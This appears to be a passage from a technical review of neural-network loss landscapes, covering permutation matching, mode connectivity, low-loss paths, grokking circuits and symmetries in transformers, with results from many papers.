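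Zhao and colleagues proved a result about trained solutions, but for linear networks, which have no activation function. For example, in the network y = W₂W₁x with square, invertible weight matrices, multiplying W₁ by an invertible matrix g and W₂ by g⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged, so every choice of g gives another solution. g can change smoothly from the identity to any matrix with a positive determinant, but to reach a negative determinant it would have to pass through a determinant of zero, where it has no inverse. The solutions therefore form two disconnected pieces. Swapping two neurons flips the sign of the determinant and moves a solution from one piece to the other, so all solutions are connected up to reordering of neurons. However, the connecting paths are generally curved, and the conjecture concerns straight paths.

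### Matching neurons

*Git Re-Basin*, by Samuel Ainsworth and two colleagues at the University of Washington, replaced the random search with methods that find a good ordering directly. One of them, activation matching, assumes that two neurons with the same job respond to the same inputs:

1. Run both networks on the same training examples and record the activity of every neuron.
2. For each neuron in A and each neuron in the same layer of B, multiply their activities on each example and add up the products. The sum is large if both neurons tend to be strongly active on the same examples.
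3. Pair the neurons one to one so that the total of these scores is as large as possible.
4. Reorder B's neurons to follow the pairing, moving their input and output weights with them.

Step 3 needs some care, because taking the best pair first can spoil the rest. Suppose a layer has three neurons with these scores:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
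| A3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Pairing A1 with B1 gives a total of at most 1.5, while pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives 2.0. Finding the pairing with the highest total is called the linear assignment problem, and fast exact methods for it have existed for decades.

Weight matching needs no data. It orders B's neurons to bring B's weights as close as possible to A's, which is equivalent to maximizing the dot product of the two lists of weights. For the two-neuron networks A and B from the first section, the dot product is −4 in the original order and 4 after a swap. The method therefore swaps the neurons, which makes the two networks identical and removes the barrier of 1.

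In deeper networks the layers interact, because moving a neuron changes the weights on both sides of it. *Git Re-Basin* proves that finding the best ordering is NP-hard in this case, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. Its approximate method visits the hidden layers in random order. At each layer it holds the others fixed, scores every pair of neurons by how well their input and output weights agree, and solves the assignment problem. It repeats this until nothing changes. This took three seconds for a network with three layers of 512 neurons and 33 seconds for ResNet-50. In a few trials with a randomly reordered copy of a network, the method recovered the exact ordering after three or four passes.

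A third method adjusts the ordering by gradient descent to lower the loss of the network halfway between A and B. It gave the lowest barriers but took far more computation, and the improvement over the other two was fairly small.

### Barriers before and after matching

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier between networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons. On CIFAR-10, matching left a barrier between ResNet-20 networks of standard width. The barrier shrank as the networks became wider, and with wide enough networks *Git Re-Basin* was the first to eliminate it between independently trained ResNets.

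According to Kiss and colleagues, the networks had to be 16 to 32 times the standard width, and in their own experiments large barriers remained at the standard width and at twice that. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so a ResNet-20 that is 32 times as wide has about 280 million weights instead of 274,000. The experiments on VGG-16, an older and larger design, stopped at four times the standard width because a network eight times as wide ran out of GPU memory. For ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, matching cut the barrier by only 67%.

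*Git Re-Basin* lists other cases where matching failed, including networks early in training, VGG networks on MNIST, and small digit classifiers trained with an unsuitable step size. These failures don't refute the conjecture, because a better ordering might still exist. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied the theory of networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. They found that, as width increases, the barrier left after reordering falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

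*Git Re-Basin* describes two hand-built classifiers small enough to check completely. Each has two hidden layers of two neurons and decides whether a point (x₁, x₂) in a square has x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. One network tests x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, and the other does the reverse. Both return −relu(x₁) − relu(−x₂) at every point of the square, but none of the four possible reorderings of the neurons removes the loss barrier between them. Without reordering, the network halfway between them gives every point the same answer. The example does not refute the conjecture, because SGD did not produce these networks, but it shows that the conjecture cannot be true of every minimum. Whatever keeps SGD away from such pairs must come from the training process.

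### Repairing the midpoint

In *REPAIR*, Keller Jordan and the four researchers who had proposed the conjecture showed that much of the remaining barrier has a simple statistical cause in standard networks.

Consider a neuron in the first layer of the network halfway between A and B. Before the activation function, its value is the average of the values X₁ and X₂ of the two matched neurons. If these vary equally across inputs and have correlation c, then

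variance of (X₁ + X₂)/2 = (0.5 + 0.5c) × variance of X₁

If two neurons are identical, their correlation c is 1 and their average varies as much as they do. Matched neurons in real networks typically have a correlation of about 0.4, so their average keeps only 70% of the variance. This calculation is exact only for the first layer, but the loss of variance seems to compound with depth. By the last layer of a 35-layer network, the neurons gave almost the same output for every picture, which makes classification impossible.

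The remedy is to rescale and shift each neuron in the mixed network so that its mean and standard deviation match the averages from the two original networks. This takes a pass over about 5,000 training examples and no further training. The table shows test accuracy at the midpoint between two matched networks.

| Network and data | Matching only | Matching and repair |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
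| ResNet-20 at 8 times the width, batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20 at 8 times the width, layer normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Below 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50 at double width, ImageNet | Below 1% | 64.2% |

The barrier almost vanished for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the original networks scored 95.5%. On ImageNet, the barrier was still 20.1 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 12.9 for the double-width version.

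The two ResNet-20 rows also explain why two studies got conflicting results. In 2020 Singh and Jaggi found a 16-point barrier between ResNet-18 networks, while *Git Re-Basin* found no barrier despite using a less flexible matching method. Standard ResNets use batch normalisation, which applies a fixed rescaling to each neuron after training. *Git Re-Basin* used layer normalisation instead, which computes a new scale for every input and so offsets some of the lost variance.

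A rescaled network no longer lies on the straight line between A and B, and *REPAIR* acknowledges that its results depend on more than reordering. The results suggest that good networks lie close to the line, which is a weaker claim than the conjecture that the line itself has no barriers.

### Transformers and mixtures of experts

Reordering works less well for transformers, which have many more ways to change their weights without changing their function. Theus and colleagues group these into four classes, each of which contains the one before:

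- Permutations reorder neurons.
- Semi-permutations can also split one unit into several weighted parts. An attention head, for example, can become two heads whose outputs add up to the original.
- Orthogonal transformations rotate or reflect a whole vector of activity. They apply to the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. The normalisation step there depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves, and the neighbouring weights can undo the rotation.
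- Invertible transformations apply where two weight matrices meet with nothing nonlinear between them, as happens inside an attention head.

The paper's best method, learned matching, starts from weight matching and then uses gradient descent to adjust the transformations, lowering the loss of mixtures near the midpoint. The paper tests it on six-layer image classifiers with a 256-dimensional residual stream, and on two six-layer language models in the style of GPT-2 with a 512-dimensional residual stream. The smallest GPT-2 that OpenAI released has twelve layers. The table gives the loss barriers.

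| Method | Image transformer, CIFAR-10 | Image transformer, CIFAR-100 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream reordered only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the method may rotate the residual stream, so for these image models the rotation removes the remaining barrier. For the language models, the barrier comes close to zero but does not reach it. A barrier of 0.41 means that the mixed model gives the correct next token a probability about a third lower, on geometric average, than the original models do. Without matching, the probability is nearly 80 times lower.

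How many such transformations exist depends on how a transformer represents word order. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compares two common schemes. An attention head decides how much one token should draw on another by comparing a query vector with a key vector. Multiplying all the queries by any invertible matrix and compensating with its inverse in the keys leaves every comparison unchanged. The original transformer adds position signals to its input, which preserves this freedom. Rotary encoding, used in Llama and many later language models, instead rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. These rotations come between the matrix and its inverse, so the two cancel only if the matrix commutes with the rotations. For a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters in the matrix from 4,096 to 64.

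Tran and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, two attention layers that compute the same function differ only by these transformations and the order of their heads. For a single attention layer, then, an exact match in function implies a copy. Tran and colleagues also criticise Theus and colleagues for overlooking the freedom to transform weights inside the heads, and report that whether linear connectivity appears, and how reliably, depends crucially on the positional encoding. Rotary encoding leaves fewer ways to rewrite a network without changing its function, so fewer minima in the landscape of a model that uses it can be exact copies of one another.

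Many large language models are mixtures of experts, in which a small gate sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, show that the gate adds two symmetries. Reordering the experts along with their scores, or adding the same amount to every expert's score, leaves the model's output unchanged. The paper reports linear connectivity after matching experts, both in models that use every expert for each input and in models that select a few. Its proof does not cover symmetries inside the experts.

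### When neurons cannot trade places

If independent runs differ only in the order of their neurons, then networks whose neurons are not interchangeable should need no matching. Researchers have built such networks, for instance by fixing a different random subset of each neuron's weights before training. Only some of these designs produce runs that connect in a straight line without matching. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the difference.

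Suppose the second input is always a tenth of the first in the training data, and one neuron has no connection to the first input. That neuron can still match the output of a neuron that uses the first input, by giving the second input a weight ten times as large. The two neurons can swap roles on this data even though they have different connections in the architecture. Real data contain many such regularities. For example, the brightness of a missing pixel can often be predicted from its neighbours.

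What separates the two neurons is cost. Bürgin and colleagues define the cost of a function h for neuron i as the smallest weights with which that neuron can compute it on the data:

cost(h, i) = min { ‖w‖ : neuron i with trainable weights w computes h on the data }

Training favours small weights, so it tends to give each job to a neuron that can do it with small weights. If one assignment of jobs to neurons needs clearly smaller weights than all others, every run should arrive at it, and Bürgin and colleagues then call the neurons identifiable. They show that identifiable neurons make it possible to merge two networks' internal activity without first matching their neurons, and work out when the straight path between the networks also has low loss. Width may matter as well as asymmetry, and *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) examines whether sufficiently wide ordinary networks need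 their neurons reordered.

This account supports the idea that many separate minima are versions of one solution, but it uses a looser sense of "copy". A reordered network matches the original on every possible input, while a network that relies on a regularity in the data matches it only where that regularity holds. The two neurons in the example would respond differently if the second input were not a tenth of the first.

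### One reordering per pair, or one for all

Nearly all this evidence concerns pairs of networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (by Ekansh Sharma, Devin Kwok and colleagues) distinguishes two claims that earlier work had run together:

- Weak linear connectivity: for every pair of networks A and B, some reordering of B removes the barrier to A. The reordering may depend on the pair.
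- Strong linear connectivity: every network has a single reordering, chosen once, such that no barrier remains between any two of the reordered networks.

Only the strong claim would make the landscape convex after reordering. For that, one would have to choose one copy of each network and fit all the chosen copies into the same convex region. Suppose B′ is a copy of B with no barrier to A, and C′ is a copy of C with no barrier to A. The weak claim still allows a barrier between B′ and C′. Some other copy C″ may connect to B′, but C″ may have a barrier to A. Every pair can then share a basin even though no basin holds all three. (Strictly speaking, convexity also requires low loss inside the triangle, which three flat edges do not guarantee.)

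People often quote Entezari and colleagues' formal conjecture as the weak claim, although with one further assumption it implies the strong one. To test the strong claim, Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, A, B and C, reordered A and B to match C, and measured the barrier between the reordered A and B. The barrier fell as the networks became wider, but it stayed far higher than the barrier after matching A and B directly. They think the trend suggests that strong connectivity may hold for extremely wide networks. The matching methods may also contribute to the remaining barrier, since two imperfect matches to C can add up to a poor match between A and B.

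In the same paper, Sharma and colleagues matched two VGG-16 networks at the end of training, then applied the same reordering to versions saved earlier in the two runs. The reordering connected these earlier versions too, with an error barrier between 3% and 8% throughout training, compared with about 70% for the finished networks without matching. This suggests that matched neurons developed in similar ways from early in the two runs.

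They also pruned one network by repeatedly removing its smallest weights, then transferred the pattern of surviving weights to the other. After matching, the second network could be retrained to full accuracy with about 7% of its weights, whereas the pattern transferred without matching failed at every level of pruning. This is more direct evidence of shared internal structure than a low barrier, because it concerns which connections the networks need.

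*Git Re-Basin* merged up to 32 networks by repeatedly matching each one to the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) objects that this average need not lie in any basin, since averaging unmatched networks usually ruins them. It proposes merging in rounds instead, so that eight networks become four, then two, then one. This avoids the bad average, but every round after the first matches networks that are themselves mixtures, so success would not show that the original eight fit into one basin. According to Theus and colleagues, Crisostomi and colleagues (2024) match all the networks together, requiring the reorderings to be consistent so that going from A to B to C gives the same result as going straight from A to C.

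A star-shaped region is an intermediate possibility between weak connectivity and a single convex basin. In such a region, one central network connects in a straight line to all the others, but the others need not connect to each other. Tran and colleagues cite work by Sonthalia and colleagues (2025) that identifies regions of this kind.

### From a shared basin to a shared algorithm

Entezari and colleagues suggested that, under their conjecture, all basins hold essentially the same function, so there is no need to search more than one. Concluding that the basins also share an algorithm requires two further premises. The first is that reordering a network's neurons changes neither its function nor its circuit, apart from the neurons' labels. This follows directly from the mathematics. The second is that two networks with no barrier between them run the same algorithm. This is unproved, and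 the hand-built networks A and C from the first section show that it is false as a general rule.

The second premise is also the converse of Lubana and colleagues' conjecture. A person could accept both, and the dispute between the two views would then be about how often barriers remain after matching.

Matching experiments give reasons to doubt that low barriers mean identical computation. Matched neurons had a correlation of 0.4, but in exact copies it would be 1. Kiss and colleagues also found small gains in accuracy near each end of the line between two matched networks, whereas mixing a network with a matched exact copy of itself would change nothing. The gains vanished when they moved the same distance in a random direction, so the partner network seems to contribute something useful that the first one lacks.

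*Git Re-Basin* and *REPAIR* also matched networks trained on different data. One network saw 80% of the training images for half of the CIFAR-100 classes and 20% for the other half, and the second network saw the reverse. Each was better at the classes it had seen more often. After matching, some linear interpolations between their weights had a lower loss on the full test set than either network, so networks with clearly different abilities can still combine well.

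These results better fit a weaker version of the copy view, in which wide networks trained on the same images learn largely overlapping sets of features, arranged in different orders and with some variation. *Git Re-Basin* suggests something similar for narrow networks, where one network's neurons may correspond to blends of several neurons in the other. A close one-to-one match is easier to find when each layer has more neurons.

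The fine-tuned BERT classifiers are harder to reconcile with this view, because a barrier separated the two groups even though their neurons were already lined up. The search for a better match did not include rotations of the residual stream, but these probably do not explain the barrier, because all the classifiers started from the same pretrained network and had little reason to end up rotated relative to one another. The models in which Theus and colleagues found rotations so important had started from different random weights.

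## The view that basins and algorithms do not line up

Both earlier views assume that a properly defined basin holds only one way of solving the task. A 2023 online essay about visible basins in the loss landscape disputes this. Its example is grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later starts to give correct answers on new data.

### One descent, two algorithms

According to the essay, a network that groks is already building the general circuit while memorisation produces most of its output and nearly all of the visible fall in loss. People often picture the two stages as separate, with the network descending into a basin for memorisation, wandering around the bottom, and eventually finding a way into the basin for the general rule. The essay suggests imagining a separate landscape for each algorithm and adding the two together. An observer would mostly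 notice the wider basin, but gradient descent can go down both at once because the space has so many dimensions.

A simplified case shows how one low-loss region could contain both algorithms. Suppose that on a training example the right answer's score beats every wrong answer's by m + g, where m comes from memorised answers and g from a general rule. On a new example, memorisation doesn't help, so the lead is only g. A network with m = 10 and g = 0 has the same training loss as one with m = 0 and g = 10, and so does every mixture on the straight line between them. If m and g were the network's weights, the two networks would share a basin even by the strict definition, though the first is useless on new examples. Real weights affect m and g in more complicated ways, so this is only a possibility for real networks.

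A commenter on the essay suggests that networks memorise first because each memorised answer lowers the loss on its own, while a general rule helps little until all its parts work together.

### Watching a circuit form

The essay's evidence comes from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon answered all of these correctly, but it did badly on the remaining pairs until about 10,000 epochs, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

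Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the finished network and found that it adds numbers as rotations around a circle, using waves of five key frequencies. The ordinary training loss can't separate this circuit from memorisation, because both give the right answers on the training pairs. So they broke the output scores at each stage of training into waves and computed two further losses:

- Restricted loss keeps only a constant and the waves that the finished circuit uses. It is low if the general circuit can do the task by itself.
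- Excluded loss removes the key frequencies, keeps everything else, and covers only the training pairs. It is low if the network can answer them without the general circuit. Memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies, so removing five hardly affects them.

These measures split the training run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
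|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The general circuit therefore formed over about 8,000 epochs without any sign of it in the training or test loss. This supports the essay's main point, but the essay overstates two details. It dates the general circuit to roughly the start of training, whereas Nanda and colleagues describe the final frequencies as unused during memorisation. It also says that memorisation determines almost all of the output until the circuit is nearly right, but the rising excluded loss suggests a more gradual transition, in which the answers on the training pairs came to depend on the key frequencies well before the test loss dropped.

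Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, and they found no grokking without it or some other form of regularisation. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and dropped sharply during cleanup. The general circuit needs smaller weights than the memorised answers, so weight decay favours it and moved the network towards it while the training loss was flat. The memorising network is at a flat minimum of the training loss, but once the loss includes a penalty for large weights, it is on a slope and not at a minimum.

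It is unclear how far this generalises. The essay notes that the grokking network has far more weights than its task needs, unlike large language models. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough training data, the test loss fell along with the training loss instead of after a delay. Their two measures also require knowing the finished circuit, so nobody could have used them to predict it.

The essay nevertheless offers a speculative warning for AI safety. Even if developers shape the landscape so that a well-behaved algorithm has the largest basin, another algorithm that could reach a lower loss might be forming in the network all along, unnoticed.

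### Is every new piece of circuitry a new basin?

The best reply in the comments defines a basin differently, so that two points share one only if internal symmetries relate them and the networks have the same intermediate results as well as the same outputs. Under this definition, the network enters a new basin every time training adds or removes a piece of circuitry. A network that partly memorises and partly applies the rule is running a third algorithm, and training passes through dozens of basins between the time the training loss flattens and the time grokking ends. In the example with m and g, every point on the line would be its own basin.

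Another commenter asked whether the curves that Nanda and colleagues measured are evidence against these dozens of basins. The curves don't settle this, because we would expect smooth curves from both many small steps and movement within one region.

This definition makes basins match algorithms, but one can no longer find the basins by measuring the loss, because neighbouring basins can have the same training loss and no barrier between them. The definition also joins points that the loss separates. Swapping two neurons is an internal symmetry, so the two-neuron networks A and B from the first section would share a basin despite the barrier of 1 between them. Finally, the definition is more fine-grained than what most people mean when they ask whether two networks learned the same thing. Two runs that add numbers by the same method, but with slightly different intermediate values, would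 count as running different algorithms.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The essay is right that the visible fall in loss doesn't reveal which circuits a network is building, and the reply doesn't deny this. The reply is right that a network partway through training differs from both the memorising network and the final one, so sharing a low-loss region doesn't prove that two networks run the same algorithm. Neither side has shown that the memorising network and the final one share a basin in the sense that loss stays low along the straight line between them. Restricted and excluded loss track a single run along its curved training path, and they don't measure the loss on the straight line between two of its stages.

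Another objection in the comments is based on the experiments on text classifiers and planted cues, which seem to show that networks share a basin exactly when they generalise alike. The reply there is that those experiments tested straight paths between networks, and training has no reason to follow a straight path.

### Bending the line

Two groups independently found curved low-loss paths in 2018. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, used simple curves with trainable bends. Lubana and colleagues took over this method for the quadratic paths between their cue-using and cue-ignoring networks. The two end networks stay fixed, and only the weights θ₁₂ that set the bend change. Each training step picks a random position t on the curve, runs the network θ(t) found there, and adjusts θ₁₂ to lower its loss:

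gradient for θ₁₂ = 2t(1 − t) × gradient of the loss at θ(t)

The factor 2t(1 − t) is largest in the middle of the curve and zero at the ends, so the middle of the curve influences the bend most.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, looked for the path with the lowest possible peak:

height(A, B) = min over all paths from A to B of [ highest loss on the path ]

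No one can compute this exactly for a network with millions of weights. They approximated it with AutoNEB, a method from molecular physics:

1. Place a few intermediate networks, called pivots, at equal distances along the straight line from A to B.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each pivot and discard the part that points along the path. Move the pivot downhill using only the sideways part, since otherwise pivots would slide away from the high ground that the method needs to examine.
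3. Space the pivots out evenly again and repeat.
4. After a thousand or two such steps, check the loss between neighbouring pivots. Add new pivots wherever it is much higher than the pivots on either side would suggest.
5. Run 14 of these cycles, with smaller steps in the later ones.

Draxler and colleagues found ten minima for each of several image classifiers by training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 from different random starting weights. The training loss stayed almost constant along paths between the minima, while the test error rose slightly. For the ResNets and DenseNets, no two minima shared more than 70% of their misclassified test images, so the connected networks were not just copies of one another.

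Curved paths have a property that straight ones lack. A path from A to B followed by a path from B to C is itself a path from A to C, so

height(A, C) ≤ the larger of height(A, B) and height(B, C)

If one network has low-loss paths to all the others, every pair is connected through it. Joining two straight lines doesn't generally make another straight line, which is why networks can connect in pairs without fitting into one basin. Draxler and colleagues chained paths together to replace bad ones with detours through other minima, and suggested that all the minima belong to one connected region of low loss. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found multi-dimensional low-loss regions that join many independently trained networks.

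If any low-loss path between two networks puts them in the same basin, a network's basin does not identify its algorithm. The cue-using and cue-ignoring networks share a basin under this definition, although they respond in opposite ways when the cue changes.

### Paths between independently trained networks

The early evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) report in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* that a bug in Garipov and colleagues' training script restricted the method to networks that were already close together. The two ResNet-50 networks that Garipov and colleagues connected on ImageNet had also started from the same pretrained model. When Tian and colleagues ran AutoNEB four times with its original settings, the highest training loss on the path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, compared with about 0.01 for a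 trained network and about 2.3 for an untrained one on the same task.

A failed search doesn't prove that no path exists, because AutoNEB only gives an upper limit on the height of the loss barrier. Draxler and colleagues had warned that the method can get stuck, which was why they used detours. Still, these reruns left it uncertain whether independently trained networks are generally connected by low-loss paths.

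Tian and colleagues then developed a more reliable method that changes network A into network B a layer at a time, generally starting near the input:

1. Move the chosen layer's weights a small distance towards B's.
2. Rescale them to their original variance, because averaging unrelated weights shrinks it.
3. Train the network for a few steps to bring the loss back down, then rescale again.
4. Repeat until the layer is close to B's, then include the next layer.

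They repeated this for three architectures on CIFAR-10, including a small transformer, with at least ten pairs of networks for each, and the training loss stayed below 0.1 throughout. With careful tuning, it stayed below 0.006 for one pair of ResNet-18 networks. The method also worked on several newer image classifiers, and an extended version connected networks trained with different amounts of weight decay. Tian and colleagues suggest that all networks found by SGD may lie in a single connected low-loss region.

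Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, extended the method to a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by gradually removing noise, and to NanoCLIP, which matches photographs with captions. Moving all the layers at once made the loss harder to keep low, so they moved the layers in an order suited to each architecture. They worked inwards from both ends of the diffusion model and alternated between the image and text halves of NanoCLIP. The training loss stayed below 0.04 for the diffusion model and peaked at 0.09 for NanoCLIP, compared with 6.69 on AutoNEB's path. Each path took more than two days to compute on one graphics card. The paths stopped slightly short of their targets, with some layers still up to a tenth of the original distance away.

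The training loss stays constant along such a path, but other behaviour can change a lot. In Tian and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments, the test loss rose along the path. Yao and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures at each of 41 points on the diffusion path. Picture quality, judged by a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, was generally worse between the two ends, even though the training loss had barely changed. Behaviour also changed along the curves between cue-using and cue-ignoring networks. Curved paths show that one network can be changed gradually into another while still fitting the training data, but the networks in between may solve the task differently from both.

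### Must such a path exist?

According to a proposition by Lubana and colleagues, a large enough network always has a low-loss path between two minima, even when the minima have entirely different mechanisms. They present it as a consequence of two earlier results, one by Şimşek and colleagues and one by Quynh Nguyen.

A commenter on the essay, who had first cited the proposition as proven, later objected that the first of these results doesn't support it, and the objection seems right. The theorem of Şimşek and colleagues assumes a single solution up to reordering, so it joins only copies that use the same mechanism. Their stronger result, for wider networks with one hidden layer, connects all zero-loss points, but it requires training data that cover the whole input space. Two networks with zero loss on every possible input compute the same function, so they can't be mechanistically dissimilar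 in Lubana and colleagues' sense.

The commenter later concluded that the other source, Nguyen's (2019) *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, is sufficient. Its theorem doesn't assume a unique solution. A sublevel set contains all weight settings whose loss is at or below some level. If the set is connected, a path joins any two of its points without the loss rising above that level. Nguyen proves that every sublevel set is connected if the first hidden layer has at least two neurons per training example, later layers get steadily narrower, and the activation function resembles leaky relu, which gives negative inputs a small slope instead of setting them to zero. With ordinary relu, every hidden layer needs two neurons per example.

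Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, nearly halved the requirement for functions like leaky relu. With N training examples, N + 1 neurons in the first layer are enough. The proof extends the trick with a spare neuron from the first section:

1. Adjust the first layer, without changing the loss, until its outputs on the N examples are linearly independent. A weighted sum of the neurons can then produce any list of N numbers.
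2. With more than N neurons, at least one must be a weighted sum of the others on the training data. Let the others take over its work, so that it becomes idle.
3. Use the idle neuron to give one position in A's first layer the same input weights as in B's. Repeat until the two first layers are identical.
4. Connect the remaining layers, which is possible because the first layer's outputs are linearly independent.

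This proof requires a first layer wide enough to fit any labels, including random ones. It doesn't guarantee that the network's algorithm stays the same along the path, and it doesn't constrain the network's outputs on new inputs. It supports the proposition because it doesn't depend on which algorithms the networks implement.

The 2021 paper also shows that a network with one hidden layer of N neurons can have disconnected zero-loss solutions. In its example, no zero-loss path joins a network to a copy of itself with two neurons swapped, so the two disconnected solutions implement the same algorithm. The example also requires at least as many outputs as hidden neurons. A ten-class classifier would meet that condition only with ten or fewer hidden neurons, so the result doesn't show that ordinary networks with fewer than N hidden neurons have disconnected solutions.

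### Networks of realistic size

Nguyen's condition for relu would require 100,000 neurons in every hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The connections between two such layers alone would have ten billion weights. Even the grokking network doesn't meet the condition, with 512 neurons in its hidden layer for about 3,830 training pairs. Language models have trillions of training tokens and layers of at most tens of thousands of neurons. The theorem also covers only fully connected networks, and Nguyen notes that it doesn't directly apply to the image classifiers in which the 2018 papers found paths.

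A simpler argument needs much less width, provided that the network has room for both algorithms. Take two networks with one hidden layer and suppose that each uses at most half of its neurons. Build B's circuit in the idle half of A, then gradually reduce the output weights of A's circuit while increasing those of B's. The output along the way is (1 − t)f_A + t f_B, where f_A and f_B are the two networks' outputs. For a convex loss such as squared error,

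L ≤ (1 − t)L(A) + tL(B)

so there is no barrier, however different the two algorithms are. The idle neurons then make it possible to move B's circuit to its proper position. Something similar happens in grokking, where the general circuit forms beside the memorised answers and then takes over from them.

Trained networks seldom leave half their neurons idle, but some can lose half of them without much harm. According to Şimşek and colleagues, Kuditipudi and colleagues proved in 2019 that low-loss paths made of straight segments connect ReLU networks with this property. Researchers can test a particular pair of networks for this property, which they cannot do with an abstract requirement for enough parameters.

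*From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (Baturin, 2026) proves a result that requires no condition on the number of training examples. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, limited input weights and a penalty on output weights. The barrier on the best path between two nearly optimal networks of this kind shrinks as the width m grows, at least as fast as m^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving this bound requires 2,048 times as many neurons. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 inputs, so for image classifiers the bound hardly falls as width grows. In Baturin's experiments on small problems, barriers were much lower than the bound, and the largest gap measured across 720 pairs of networks with at least 16 neurons was 0.0000166.

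For deep networks of ordinary width, the evidence for connected minima comes from searches that found paths between them. Tian and colleagues say they know of no theory that formally supports a single connected region. The proposition may well hold for the ResNet-18 networks that Lubana and colleagues trained, but the theorems they cite don't establish it.

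## Loss barriers between networks that compute the same function

The hand-built networks A and B from the first section compute the same function despite the barrier between them. A barrier between trained networks could still usually indicate a difference in computation, but *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) describes trained networks that have large barriers between them and give almost identical answers.

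### Fifty networks and one task

Konda trained 50 small transformers to decide whether an elliptic curve has rank 0 or rank 1, changing only the random seed. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, which has finitely many rational solutions if the rank is 0 and infinitely many if it is 1. For each curve, the networks received 128 numbers derived from how many solutions the equation has modulo various primes.

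The networks have two layers and about 500,000 weights. On average, they correctly classified 98.7% of the rank 0 curves and 99.5% of the rank 1 curves. Konda measured accuracy at 21 evenly spaced points on the line between each pair of networks and defined the barrier as 1 minus the lowest accuracy. The table covers all 1,225 pairs.

| | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy barrier | 0.18 | 0.556 | 0.89 |
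| Agreement on test curves | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.5% |

Guessing would give a barrier of about 0.5, so a typical line passes through a network that does no better than chance. The highest barrier, 0.89, means that one mixture was only 11% accurate. Reversing its answers would make it 89% accurate, so it still separated the two kinds of curve but swapped their labels.

### Do the fifty networks share a method?

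The networks' accuracy alone guarantees most of the 99.2% agreement. With only two possible answers, two networks disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If each is wrong on about 0.9% of the curves, they must agree on at least 98.2%, even if they never make the same mistake. The measured agreement implies that slightly more than half of one network's mistakes also occur in another. This overlap could come from a shared method or from some curves being hard for any method.

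The test data also closely resembled the training data. All the curves came from one database, and about 60% of the test curves had exactly the same input as a training curve, because different curves can produce the same 128 numbers. The network that Konda studied most closely was still 98.9% accurate on curves with no close relative in the training set, so it wasn't just recalling memorized answers. But Konda did not compare the networks on unusual inputs, where two methods would be most likely to give different answers.

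Measurements inside the networks are better evidence of a shared method, and three of them cover all 50:

- In the first layer, 198 of the 200 attention heads attended more to numbers at prime positions than to the others. The numbers at prime positions determine the rest (before scaling, the 15th is the product of the third and the fifth), so the networks seem to have picked up the same arithmetic structure.
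- A linear formula applied to each network's final internal activity closely predicted the logarithm of a quantity called the L-value for rank 0 curves. The L-value is zero for curves of rank 1, so it is what a good classifier would want to estimate.
- The neurons of the second layer had the most influence on the answer. Their combined contribution was 7.5 times that of a single attention head.

Attention is the weakest of the three. In the network that Konda examined in detail, the number for the prime 11 received the most attention but was not among the ten inputs with the largest effect on the answer. The number for 31 had the largest effect but received almost no attention.

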